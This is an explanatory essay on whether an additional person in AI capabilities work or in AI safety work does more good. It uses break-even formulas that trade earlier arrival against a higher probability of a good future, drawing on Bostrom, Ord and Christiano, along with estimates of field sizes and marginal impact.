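# Choosing Between AI Capabilities Work and AI Safety Work: Bringing a Good Future Sooner or Making It More Likely

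## The argument and its assumptions

People who want to do good with a career or a donation in artificial intelligence (AI) often choose between capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety work, which aims to lower the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. A common argument for safety work starts from the claim that advanced AI is coming in any case. One more person in capabilities work then only brings a good future slightly nearer, while one more person in safety work makes that future slightly more likely. Because the future could last for millions or billions of years, making a good one slightly more likely is worth far more than reaching it slightly sooner. The argument is made mainly by researchers who worry about risks from AI and by people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

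A machine-learning researcher has two job offers. One team wants her to make training large models more efficient, so that the same budget buys a more capable system. The other wants her to find ways to detect when a model deceives its users. The pay is similar, she expects to be about equally good at both jobs, and she wants to take the one that does more good.

### Terms and symbols

Capabilities work is research, engineering or investment whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Developing better model architectures, training algorithms or chips counts, but building a scheduling app on an existing model hardly does. In the discussion under *Request stop advancing AI capabilities*, one participant makes a similar distinction, advising job-seekers to "work on applications of existing AI, not the frontier".

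Safety work is work done mainly to lower the chance that advanced AI leads to catastrophe. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Because capabilities work is defined by its effects and safety work by its aim, a single job can be both. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better behaved and also easier to sell. *Dual useness is a ratio* treats it as both alignment and capabilities work, and proposes judging such techniques by how much they accelerate AI for each unit of useful alignment. The argument is easiest to assess for jobs near the ends of that scale, such as the two offers above.

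Marginal impact is the difference one additional person or dollar makes, given what everyone else would do. It can be much smaller than the value of what the person produces, and the marginal impacts of a group's members may not add up to the impact of the group. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, describes two teams that announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture, a famous mathematical problem, on the same day. Suppose the teams worked independently, a second proof adds nothing, and without either team the proof would have taken another ten years. Then neither team made any difference on its own, because the other would have delivered the proof that day anyway, but together they brought it forward by a decade. The same can happen in AI, where several companies pursue the same advances at once.

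The good outcome is a lasting, flourishing future after advanced AI arrives, and p is its probability. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The simple form of the argument allows only these two outcomes, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − p. It leaves out futures that are neither, such as a long, mediocre one. The horizon T is the number of years the good future would last, or the equivalent number of years at full value.

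A capabilities worker brings the good future forward by δt years, and a safety worker raises its probability p by Δp. Both quantities are tiny for one person. As an illustration, δt might be a few hours and Δp one in a million. The argument compares them using expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If catastrophe counts as zero and each good year as one unit, a 50 per cent chance of a good future lasting 1,000 years has an expected value of 500 good years.

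In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a pure gain in time as moving the whole internal clock of civilisation forward, so that the curve of people's quality of life shifts to the left. He contrasts this with "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". He also notes that when only some domains advance, the ones left behind may hold back further progress. An AI researcher advances only one domain, so treating her contribution as a shift of the entire good future is a small concession to the side that favours acceleration.

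### Early statements

No single canonical text sets out the whole argument as career advice. In a paper on space colonisation and technological delay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) compared the value of reaching a good future sooner with that of making it more likely. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. *Differential intellectual progress*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that draws on Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, recommends that work on AI safety outpace work on AI capability, so that safe superhuman systems come before arbitrary ones. This advice is for a whole field, so someone choosing between two job offers still has to work out what it implies for her.

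Paul Christiano, later a prominent alignment researcher, argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013) that faster progress changes how soon people reach a destination but not which destination they reach. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), he asked what would follow if the world of 1900 magically replaced the world of 1800. He answered that the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant to live through, but in the long run all the same things would happen a hundred years sooner. Applying this to AI, he wrote that faster progress would be "a huge boon for this generation's welfare", but that a better understanding of how AI will develop was probably more important because it makes an unfavourable development less likely. His claim was less sweeping than Bostrom's. He estimated that changing the direction of intellectual progress was roughly ten times as valuable as speeding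 it up, and admitted some hesitation because so few people shared his view.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned a similar idea into advice for individual researchers, in a passage Häggström quotes at length. Bostrom argues that the value of a discovery is only the value of having the information earlier than we otherwise would. Machines or enhanced humans may soon do mathematics and philosophy far better than anyone now alive, so he concludes that some of the best minds should leave the eternal questions for later and work on "increasing the chance that we will actually have competent successors". He was thinking of mathematicians and philosophers, and wanted them to postpone pure theory, not the building of AI. But his reasoning is the same, since he values a better chance that things go well over a slightly earlier discovery.

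By 2017 the conclusion was standard in effective altruism. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, Benjamin Todd (2017), a cofounder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that preventing existential risks is the most important thing people can do, once they count everyone who could exist in the future. He named AI among the dangers, alongside cyber-attacks and pandemics.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* is the most direct treatment of the choice between capabilities and safety jobs. The organisation asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and they disagreed. One respondent advised talented people to choose safety because doing so has "double the amount of impact", buying time before advanced AI arrives and speeding up alignment research. Another wrote that the first-order effect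 of capabilities work is to hasten the destruction of everything.

Both of these respondents hold that bringing AI forward does harm, which is a stronger claim than the argument requires. In the argument's simple form, capabilities work does good, but less than safety work does. A person can accept this without believing that a later arrival would be safer. The weaker claim should persuade more people, but it gives less guidance to anyone who suspects that a capabilities job is harmful and wants to know whether to refuse it outright.

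Other respondents were relaxed about capabilities jobs because one person contributes so little. One pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds 1/6,000, and thought the benefits of having safety-minded people throughout the field were likely to be much larger. Another agreed that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else equal, but thought that better skills and influence inside a company could easily outweigh one engineer's effect. If δt is small, turning down a capabilities job delays progress very little and taking one speeds it up very little, so the choice depends on the job's other effects. 80,000 Hours' own review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab*, concludes that "it's complicated" and warns that some of these roles could be very harmful.

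### The five premises

The premises below are a reconstruction. The contrast between speed and destination comes from Christiano, the importance of a long future from Bostrom, and the application to choosing a job from *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours' advice.

1. Advanced AI will arrive in any case, so one more capabilities worker changes only when it arrives. (False if progress hangs on particular people, or if their work affects which kind of AI comes first or how safe it is.)
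2. Whether advanced AI goes well is unsettled, and safety work can make a good outcome more likely. (False if the outcome is already fixed, or if safety research cannot influence it.)
3. Safety work does not itself change the date of arrival much. (False if safety research also makes AI more capable or more marketable, or holds it up for long.)
4. The good future would last so long that a small shift in its start matters little. (False if that future is short, if its value keeps compounding, or if future people count for little.)
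5. The two marginal effects are not so unequal in size that they cancel this advantage. (False if one capabilities worker gains a great deal of time, or one safety worker adds next to no probability.)

Therefore one more person in safety work does more good than one more person in capabilities work.

Premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. The argument requires only that one person's career does not decide whether AI arrives, not that AI is unstoppable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold capabilities back considerably as AI becomes transformatively powerful. Governments might do that together, but a researcher cannot do it by turning down a job offer, and her marginal impact is the difference her choice makes given what governments do.

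People who regard progress as fragile raise a more awkward problem for premise 1. In Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue*, one speaker contrasts effective altruists, who tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, with a "progress community" that thinks it depends heavily on people driving it forward. On this second view, inventive periods were brief for most of history. If AI progress were that fragile, a capabilities worker would slightly raise the chance that the good future comes at all, so she too would have a Δp, which would need to be compared with the safety worker's. But billions of dollars already go into capabilities work, as one of the 80,000 Hours respondents noted, so a general loss of momentum does not look like the main danger.

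Capabilities work might also change p as well as the date, in which case the choice is no longer between a pure gain in time and a pure gain in probability. Someone who thinks that language models are unusually easy to align could work on their capabilities so that the first superintelligence is of that kind, which is the strategy that *When capabilities work is the safe bet* defends. *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* gives a different reason, which is that nobody can align a system without understanding how it works, and capabilities research may provide that understanding.

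Premise 2 does not depend on any particular level of p. Someone who gives the good outcome a 10 per cent chance and someone who gives it 90 per cent can agree that one more safety researcher adds the same small Δp. The premise is doubtful only if p is close to 0 or 1, or if the research is futile. Premise 3 has a more technical difficulty, which is that safety research can also advance capabilities. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways this can happen. Systems that do what their owners want are more useful to those owners. Teaching a system human values may also require new abilities, such as a very good model of human psychology.

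Premise 4 depends on how value grows over time as well as on how long the future lasts. *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority* describes someone choosing between two interventions. One adds 1 per cent to the expected value of the future by raising growth, and the other adds 0.1 per cent by reducing existential risk, so this person sensibly prefers growth. A second character, Bob, expects civilisation to make every possible discovery fairly soon. After that, value can increase only as fast as people spread through space, and because nothing travels faster than light, it can grow no faster than the cube of time (t³).

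The long-run benefit of a head start depends on how value grows. If value grows by 2 per cent a year for ever, a head start of half a year makes every later year about 1 per cent better, however distant. If value grows as t³, the proportional gain from a head start δt is about 3δt/t, which shrinks as t grows. After a million years, half a year's head start adds less than two parts in a million. Premise 4 therefore depends on growth eventually slowing down. Christiano argued that it must, since physical limits rule out exponential growth over cosmic spans of time, and physics supports that claim.

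Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook. Christiano expected that research into the direction of AI would affect the world much less than research that speeds it up, but he did not think this was a sufficient objection. Whether he was right depends on the exchange rate between δt and Δp. At Bostrom's rate of ten million years for one percentage point, a safety worker who raises the probability of a good future by one in a billion does as much good as a capabilities worker who brings that future forward by a year.

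## How a gain in time is compared with a gain in probability

### The cost of delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper begins with a case for hurrying. Stars are already burning, and almost all of their energy goes to waste. A spacefaring civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives, so energy that could have supported them is lost for good every year until such a civilisation exists. To estimate the loss, Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that, with advanced technology, one star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second.

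Anyone who doubts that simulated people are possible can use Bostrom's figure for biological humans. If ten billion people lived around each star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Both figures rest on speculative technology, but Bostrom's argument requires only that they be huge. Someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, and values them equally whenever they occur, seems to have an overwhelming reason to bring technology forward by even a second.

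Bostrom then argues that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could shift the date of colonisation by years or decades at most, so a delay loses a tiny fraction of the total value, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, and galaxies last longer than a billion years.

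The argument assumes the impersonal view, on which people who might come to exist count as much as people who already do. Bostrom reaches a less one-sided conclusion for those who care only about existing people. The argument also holds for someone who values things other than happiness, such as friendship, character or achievement, provided that these goods add up across people and do not count for much less because they come later.

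### The break-even formula

A simple model gives the exchange rate between time and probability for any horizon. Suppose that each year of the good future is worth one unit, and that the years before advanced AI and everything after a catastrophe are worth nothing. Suppose also that the good future would last T years, and that its end date does not depend on when it starts. If the probability of reaching it is p, its expected value is p × T.

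A capabilities worker who brings AI forward by δt adds δt good years at the start, but only if the future turns out well. Her expected contribution is p × δt, which is a fraction p·δt/T of the whole future. A safety worker who raises the probability by Δp adds Δp × T, which is a fraction Δp of the whole future. They do equal good when

Δp = p · δt / T

The table gives this break-even Δp for someone who thinks a good outcome as likely as not (p = 0.5).

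| AI arrives earlier by | T = one million years | T = one billion years |
|---|---|---|
| one hour | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| one day | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹² |
| one year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| ten years | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

With a horizon of a million years and a 50% chance of a good outcome, bringing AI forward by a year does as much good as raising that probability by one in two million. With a horizon of a billion years, an increase of one in two billion is enough. One percentage point of probability is therefore worth 20,000 years of delay on the shorter horizon and 20 million on the longer. The second figure is twice Bostrom's ten million because an earlier start has value only if the future goes well, which is assumed here to happen half the time. So pessimists about AI have less reason to hurry than optimists, even if they think hurrying adds no danger.

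Suppose the researcher with two job offers could either bring AI forward by three hours in the capabilities job or raise p by one in a million in the safety job. With a horizon of a million years, the safety job does about 6,000 times as much good. The two jobs break even at a horizon of about 170 years, and the safety job does more good at any longer horizon. If she would raise p by only one in a billion, the break-even horizon is about 170,000 years. Nobody has measured either effect, so these figures show only how the answer depends on them. The less a safety researcher can raise p, the longer the future must be for safety work to do more good, and some critics doubt we should count on a very long future.

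### Value as an area under a curve

In the model above, every good year is equally valuable. Ord lets value vary over time in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment against time, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. This area equals the average yearly value, v̄, multiplied by the number of years, T. Ord counts those years from today instead of from the arrival of AI, which makes little difference over a million years.

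The area is meaningful only if value can be added up over time. This is possible for total happiness, and for theories on which art, knowledge or equality has value at each moment. It is not possible if the value of history is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, because that average cannot be divided into separate amounts for separate years. Ord also does not discount a benefit merely because it comes later. He argues that people deserve equal treatment whenever they live, and cites evidence that most people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

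An advancement slides the rest of the curve to the left by δt. To find its value, Ord cuts the curve into three pieces:

- A is the value of the next δt years.
- B is the value of everything after that, up to the original end date.
- C is the value that a further δt years would have had if humanity had lasted beyond that date.

Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B. With it, humanity skips A and goes straight to B. What happens next depends on why humanity ends. If the end date is fixed, B finishes early and leaves room for C, so the future is worth B + C and the advancement adds C − A. For a small δt, both pieces are thin slices, and each is worth roughly its width multiplied by its height. Writing v₀ for the present yearly value and vₑ for the yearly value at the end, the advancement is worth about

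(vₑ − v₀) × δt

If the end date is movable, it comes forward by δt as well. Humanity then skips A and never gets C, so the advancement is worth about

−v₀ × δt

If a year is worth 1 today and 10 at the end, advancing everything by a year adds 9 if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 if the end also comes a year earlier. If yearly value changes by less than 5 per cent a year, these approximations are accurate to within 5 per cent for an advancement of up to a year, and much more accurate for an advancement of a few days.

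In the essay on advancing progress, Ord compares an advancement to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. If the end date moves earlier too, the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears the same music minus one good song. If the end date is fixed, it is more like playing the album in a fixed time slot, where skipping an early track leaves time for one more at the end.

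Ord gives the death of the sun and an asteroid impact as examples of fixed end dates. An end would be movable if it came from nuclear war, from running out of resources too soon, or from a technology that leads to extinction soon after its discovery. He takes no view on whether a fixed or a movable end is more likely. He suggests that economists have missed the question because many of their models let progress continue forever. He likens this to a Ponzi scheme whose debt never comes due, since such a model always has more future to bring forward.

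Advancing progress can be worthwhile on average even if the end date is probably not fixed. If the end date has a chance q of being fixed, an advancement has an expected value of (q·vₑ − v₀) × δt, which is positive whenever q is greater than v₀/vₑ. In Ord's example, the final years are ten times as good as the present, so any chance above 10 per cent is enough. If they are a million times as good, any chance above one in a million is enough. Ord thinks this is a promising way to defend the expected value of progress, and anyone who expects an astronomically valuable future should find it persuasive.

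The break-even formula assumed that the end date is certainly fixed. If the chance of that is only 10 per cent, the value of arriving early falls to about a tenth, while the value of making a good future more likely stays the same, so the case for speed over safety is weaker. If the end date is certain to move earlier too, arriving early does slight harm, and any increase in the probability of a good future is better. Ord allows that skipping a year would still be good if humanity currently does more harm than good, as someone who gives great weight to suffering on factory farms might think. It might also be good if it meant skipping that year's risk of extinction.

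### Why a longer future does not help speed

Neither of Ord's formulas for an advancement contains T, even though a year's head start leaves humanity a year ahead for as long as it survives. Humanity lives through B, which makes up nearly all of the future, and gets the same value from it with or without the head start. Only the slices at the two ends differ, and they are no bigger in a future of a billion years than in one of a million. A longer future makes a head start more valuable only if humanity is doing better at the end of it than it would be at the end of a shorter one.

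The value of reducing existential risk, by contrast, grows with the length of the future. In Ord's example, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the dangers of our time, and someone raises it to 81 per cent. This multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25 per cent. If the future is a thousand times as long, the increase is worth a thousand times as much. Ord describes three other ways to change the curve. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, a gain adds a fixed amount to the value of every year, and an enhancement makes every year better by the same proportion. In the table, s is a small fraction such as 0.01.

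| Change | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Advancement by δt, fixed end date | (vₑ − v₀) × δt |
| Advancement by δt, movable end date | −v₀ × δt |
| Speed-up by s, fixed end date | s × (vₑ − v̄) × T |
| Speed-up by s, movable end date | −s × v̄ × T |
| Gain of δv in every year | δv × T |
| Enhancement by s | s × v̄ × T |
| Rise in the chance of survival by s | s × v̄ × T |

Ord argues that a change counts as a speed-up or an enhancement, whose value grows with T as the value of reducing risk does, only if it would otherwise never have happened. He gives the example of farming, which permanently sped up human progress. People invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever did so first probably only brought the speed-up forward, which is an advancement. Even if better AI will speed up research or improve every later year, a researcher who discovers something that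 a rival lab would have found next year is in the same position. It is much easier to make a lasting difference by preventing an existential catastrophe, which is by definition permanent.

Ord's framework gives the same break-even point as the simpler model when the curve has a long, high plateau. Raising p by Δp multiplies the expected value of the future by 1 + Δp/p, so an advancement with a fixed end date matches it when

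Δp = p · (δt/T) · (vₑ − v₀)/v̄

On a long plateau far above the present level, the final year is about as good as the average year and v₀ is comparatively small, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Ord calculates that if humanity would last a million years, a one-year advancement is about as good as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival "seems much more achievable". This is a judgement, but he supports it by arguing that advancing all progress by a year might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive, working for a year.

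### Speed and direction

Like Christiano, Beckstead (2013) distinguishes speed from destination in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, and calls a change of destination a trajectory change. Beckstead writes that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly gave people electric light sooner. He counts the writing of the United States Constitution as a trajectory change, because the framers could easily have written a different one and it has been hard to change ever since. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change.

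By this test, most capabilities research resembles Edison's work. It would resemble the drafting of the Constitution if a researcher's choices settled which kind of AI the world adopted, and later developers found it impractical to switch. The case for doing capabilities work to gain that kind of influence does not depend on AI arriving sooner.

Other kinds of work can also change a trajectory. Beckstead suggests that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by some small fraction. In a comment on Ord's chapter, under *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill separates making the future better on average from making it last longer, and points out that making it better matters more if it would otherwise be worthless or worse. The argument for safety work avoids this problem by defining p as the chance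 of a flourishing future rather than of mere survival, so preventing extinction without doing anything to make the future flourish would not raise p.

Christiano's claim that faster progress matters little in the long run depends on quality of life levelling off. He expects material progress to end long before civilisation does, so that distant descendants have the same quality of life whether or not people speed up progress today.

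Ord has replied that an advancement can still be important if civilisation later levels off. If civilisation spreads to billions of billions of worlds and stays there, one extra year at that level is worth an enormous amount. With a plateau, he thinks reducing existential risk matters even more than progress, because reducing risk gains value from every year of the plateau. His reply holds only if the end date is fixed. If civilisation reaches the plateau a century earlier but also leaves it a century earlier, it gains no extra years there, and Christiano is right that the same things just happen sooner.

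### Hard cases

The simple formula could fail if the final years are far better than the average year, because the fraction (vₑ − v₀)/v̄ would then be large. Exponential growth is the worst case for safety. If value grows at a steady rate g until the end, that fraction equals g × T. T then cancels, so the break-even point becomes Δp = p·g·δt. With growth of 2 per cent a year and p = 0.5, bringing the future forward by one year would be worth one percentage point of probability, however long the future lasted. Bostrom's exchange rate would fall from ten million years per percentage point to about one.

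But physical limits rule out such growth over long periods, as Christiano argued. After 10,000 years at 2 per cent, each year would be worth 10⁸⁶ times as much as a year today, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If the value of each year rises only with the cube of time, the final year is four times as good as the average one. The break-even Δp is then four times as high, so with a billion-year horizon and p = 0.5, a year's head start is worth a gain in probability of one in 500 million instead of one in two billion. Ord notes that growth might instead follow the square of time, making the multiplier three, if each new place offers a stock of resources to use once rather than a continuing stream of value.

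Speed could matter much more if most of the future's value comes in a brief peak. Suppose that humanity lasts a billion years but gets almost all its value in a golden age of 1,000 years. A lasting advancement would make the golden age both start and finish earlier. Ord points out that an advancement does the most good if it lasts until the peak and then stops, so that the golden age starts early but ends on its original date. This would lengthen the golden age by δt years, adding about δt/1,000 of the future's value. One year would be worth 0.05 percentage points of probability at p = 0.5, a million times as much as with a plateau lasting a billion years. The T in the simple formula should therefore be the number of years at full value, not the number of years before extinction. Ord considers such extreme peaks unlikely.

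The expansion of the universe gives another reason to hurry. Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and even light sent now would never reach some of them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part we can still influence the affectable universe, and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies. It shrinks every year, and we cannot recover the galaxies that leave it. This loss does grow with the length of the future, because an extra galaxy would provide value for as long as civilisation could use it.

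*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the loss at about one part in five billion per year, or about four of the remaining 20 billion galaxies. If all galaxies are equally valuable and an earlier arrival of AI means an equally early start to space travel, bringing AI forward by a year saves one part in five billion of the value of a good future. If the probability of a good future is p = 0.5, this is worth as much as an increase of one in ten billion in that probability.

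This loss adds to the one in the simple formula, so the break-even point becomes roughly

Δp = p · δt · (1/T + 1/5,000,000,000)

For a horizon T of a billion years, expansion raises the value of speed by a fifth. For a trillion years, nearly all the value of speed comes from reaching more galaxies, because 1/T is tiny. As T grows, the value of each year gained therefore falls towards about one part in five billion of the good future, rather than towards zero as the simple formula implied.

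Whether distant galaxies are worth hurrying for also depends on what makes a civilisation valuable. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), the expansion of the universe will cut each gravitationally bound cluster of galaxies off from all the others within about 100 billion years. If value depends on people being able to reach and influence one another, there is little gain in settling beyond the largest cluster we can reach, or in setting out early enough to do so. The full one part in five billion applies only if civilisations permanently out of contact are worth as much as connected ones.

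## How much one more person changes

To use the break-even formula, the researcher with two job offers needs values for δt in the capabilities job and Δp in the safety job. She can't observe how AI would develop both with and without her, so she has to estimate what each field achieves as a whole and how much of that depends on one more person.

### Average and marginal effects

Someone considering a safety career published an estimate of one person's chance of averting disaster if AI would by default be misaligned. They gave the whole community of alignment researchers a 10 per cent chance of averting disaster in that case, and divided this by the number of people likely to work in the field. They also guessed that AI able to outperform very effective people at most economically useful work had a 20 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. If we also assume an even chance of misalignment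 and a field of 1,000 people, one person's chance of averting disaster is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 / 1,000, or one in 100,000.

A critic objected that this division gives a researcher's average effect, and that one more researcher adds less than that. A community of 500 is surely more than half as likely to succeed as a community of 1,000, since the first researchers can take the most promising problems. The critic suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort removes a constant share of the risk, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

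The marginal effect follows from the slope of that curve. If each doubling lowers the risk by an amount d, growth from N₀ members to N lowers it by d × log₂(N/N₀), and one more member lowers it by about

Δp = d / (N × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. In a field twice as large, one more member does half as much.

The average reduction in risk per researcher can be far higher than what the next recruit adds. If each doubling of the field lowered the risk by d, starting from the first researcher, a field of 1,000 would have gone through about ten doublings and lowered the risk by 10d. That is d/100 per person, about seven times what the next recruit adds. For the published estimate, the difference is small. Dividing 10 per cent by 1,000 gives an average of one ten-thousandth of the risk per person, while reductions of 5 to 10 per cent per doubling imply that the next recruit removes 0.7 to 1.4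 ten-thousandths. The results are close because, under the doubling model, the field as a whole removes much more than 10 per cent of the risk.

Another participant in the same discussion doubted that any smooth curve describes research. A brilliant person might have no chance of making AI safe alone, while a whole organisation might succeed, so returns could rise before they fall. The doubling model can allow for this if nobody knows how much effort success requires and the amount is equally likely to lie within any doubling. The expected benefit then follows the logarithmic curve, even though the actual benefit comes all at once. But someone who is sure that success would take a hundred times the present effort should expect one more recruit to add almost nothing.

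People also differ greatly in how much they contribute. Someone who does not yet know how good she will be should use the mean contribution, which a few outstanding researchers may pull far above the median. If a tenth of researchers do nine tenths of the useful work, the rest contribute on average a ninth of the mean. A researcher who discovers after a few years that she is not in the top tenth should lower her estimate of Δp, or of δt if she works on capabilities.

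### The size of the two fields

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time, or the equivalent, at known AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These figures leave out some Chinese groups, as well as many academics and others who do safety research under another name. But they include some staff at broad research institutes who spend much of their time on other subjects.

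For Mint's March 2026 column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the number was too low, but none would provide its own. The 2025 total for the field included only about 105 people at these four companies, so replacing those 105 with Glass.ai's 373 raises the total to roughly 1,400. But Glass.ai defined safety more broadly, including work to protect users' mental health, and it counted fellows on temporary contracts.

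Nobody has a comparable count of capabilities workers. The figure of 11,000 employees includes salespeople, lawyers and support staff, but leaves out Meta, the Chinese developers, universities and chip designers. The research organisation Epoch AI warns in *AI companies* against comparing staff numbers directly, because many OpenAI employees have support roles whose counterparts at Google may fall outside its AI division. Market-research firms also tend to report more employees than the press does, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*. So 10,000 capabilities workers is only a rough assumption, but it is probably closer to the truth than 1,000 or 100,000.

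If capabilities has 10,000 workers and safety has 1,000, adding 500 people to each makes the first field 5 per cent larger and the second 50 per cent larger. Diminishing returns have therefore had less time to set in on the safety side. The safety recruits do not necessarily do more good, since 5 per cent more capabilities work might be worth more than 50 per cent more safety work. Diminishing returns are also setting in quickly in safety, where technical staff grew by about 21 per cent a year between 2010 and 2025. At that rate the field doubles in less than four years, and each doubling halves what the next recruit adds.

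In a debate about programmes that train safety researchers, one participant guessed that a new safety researcher of median ability offsets the harm done by about 100 new capabilities researchers, although a ratio of one to ten also seemed reasonable. Neither ratio helps someone who thinks both kinds of work do good, because both are based on the view that capabilities work is harmful.

### An illustrative comparison

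The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose that 10,000 capabilities workers will take ten years to produce advanced AI, and that progress is proportional to the number of workers. One worker who stays for the whole period does one ten-thousandth of the work, so she brings its arrival forward by 10/10,000 = 0.001 years, or about nine hours.

On the safety side, suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, so p = 0.8, and that doubling a field of 1,000 people would cut the risk by two percentage points. One more member who works for the same ten years cuts it by

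0.02 / (1,000 × ln 2) = 0.000029

or about 0.003 percentage points. The jobs do equal good when the horizon is

T = p · δt / Δp = 0.8 × 0.001 / 0.000029 ≈ 28 years

If the good future lasts longer than that, the safety job does more good. A two-point cut is a tenth of the 20 per cent risk, which is the optimistic end of the critic's range. At the pessimistic end, a doubling would cut the risk by one point, and the two jobs would do equal good if the good future lasted about 55 years.

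Someone who thinks safety research is much less effective can read the answer from this table.

| Effect of one safety worker on p | As a probability | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 percentage points | 1 in 35,000 | 28 years |
| 10 times smaller | 1 in 350,000 | 280 years |
| 100 times smaller | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,800 years |
| 1,000 times smaller | 1 in 35 million | 28,000 years |

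Even the last horizon is much shorter than the million or billion years in Bostrom's and Ord's calculations. At a million years, the two jobs would break even only if the safety worker's effect were about 36,000 times smaller than in the first row. It could be that small if current research has almost no bearing on the systems that turn out to be dangerous, but ordinary diminishing returns would not shrink it that much in a field of this size.

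### Who would do the work otherwise

If the researcher turns down the capabilities job, the company will probably hire the runner-up. Replaceability, r, is the share of her work that would get done without her, so her true effect is (1 − r) times the effect in the example. If r is the same in both jobs, it cancels out and the break-even horizon stays at 28 years.

If r is 90 per cent in capabilities and 50 per cent in safety, her effect on the date falls to a tenth and her effect on the risk falls to a half. The horizon then shrinks to under six years. If the percentages are reversed, it grows to about 140 years. Replaceability weakens the case for safety work only if safety workers are easier to replace than capabilities workers.

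Comparing a new hire only with the runner-up underestimates her effect, because the runner-up has to work somewhere too. If he takes a job at a rival company, he displaces another candidate, who then looks elsewhere. If this chain ends with someone filling a post that would have stayed empty, her decision adds nearly a whole person to the field. If it ends with someone leaving the field, her decision adds only the difference in ability between her and the people she displaced. If the person who leaves safety research then takes a capabilities job, the calculation should include that too.

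How the chain ends depends on whether money or people are scarcer. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note on how the timing of AI affects people's influence over it, considers a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. It argues that safety work would probably be shorter of people than of money in that scenario, because it would be hard to start new projects or train newcomers in time to spend tens of billions of dollars well. A researcher who could contribute immediately would then be much harder to replace than a beginner competing for one of a fixed number of training places.

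Replaceability is uncertain in capabilities too. Rich companies can attract substitutes from the rest of the software industry, which suggests that r is high. But a company that can afford everyone it wants may hire both her and the runner-up, which would make r low. This arithmetic doesn't settle the moral question of whether it is acceptable to do harmful work because someone else would do it anyway.

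### Compute and other limits

The nine-hour figure assumes that progress depends only on labour. It also depends on compute, the processing power that runs AI systems and experiments. According to press reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for training its released models or serving customers. If a company's compute is fixed, a new researcher's experiments displace a colleague's, so she adds to progress only to the extent that her experiments are better than the ones they replace.

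A commentator who favours staying in capabilities research guessed that losing a fifth of its researchers would lengthen the time to human-level AI by only 5 to 10 per cent. If progress were proportional to labour, the increase would be 25 per cent. If the speed of progress instead varies as Lᵏ, where L is the number of researchers, the guess corresponds to a k between about 0.2 and 0.4. One worker's effect on the date is then k times as large as in the proportional case, so nine hours becomes two to four hours, and the break-even horizon falls to between 6 and 12 years.

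A small piece of evidence from OpenAI suggests that if a researcher leaves, her colleagues will quickly find a use for the processors she would have used. In August 2026 the company tightened security around its Astra model, which might have had critical capabilities for cyber-attacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the next week the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17 per cent, making up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These are one company's own figures for a single week, and work on a weaker model may be worth less than work on Astra.

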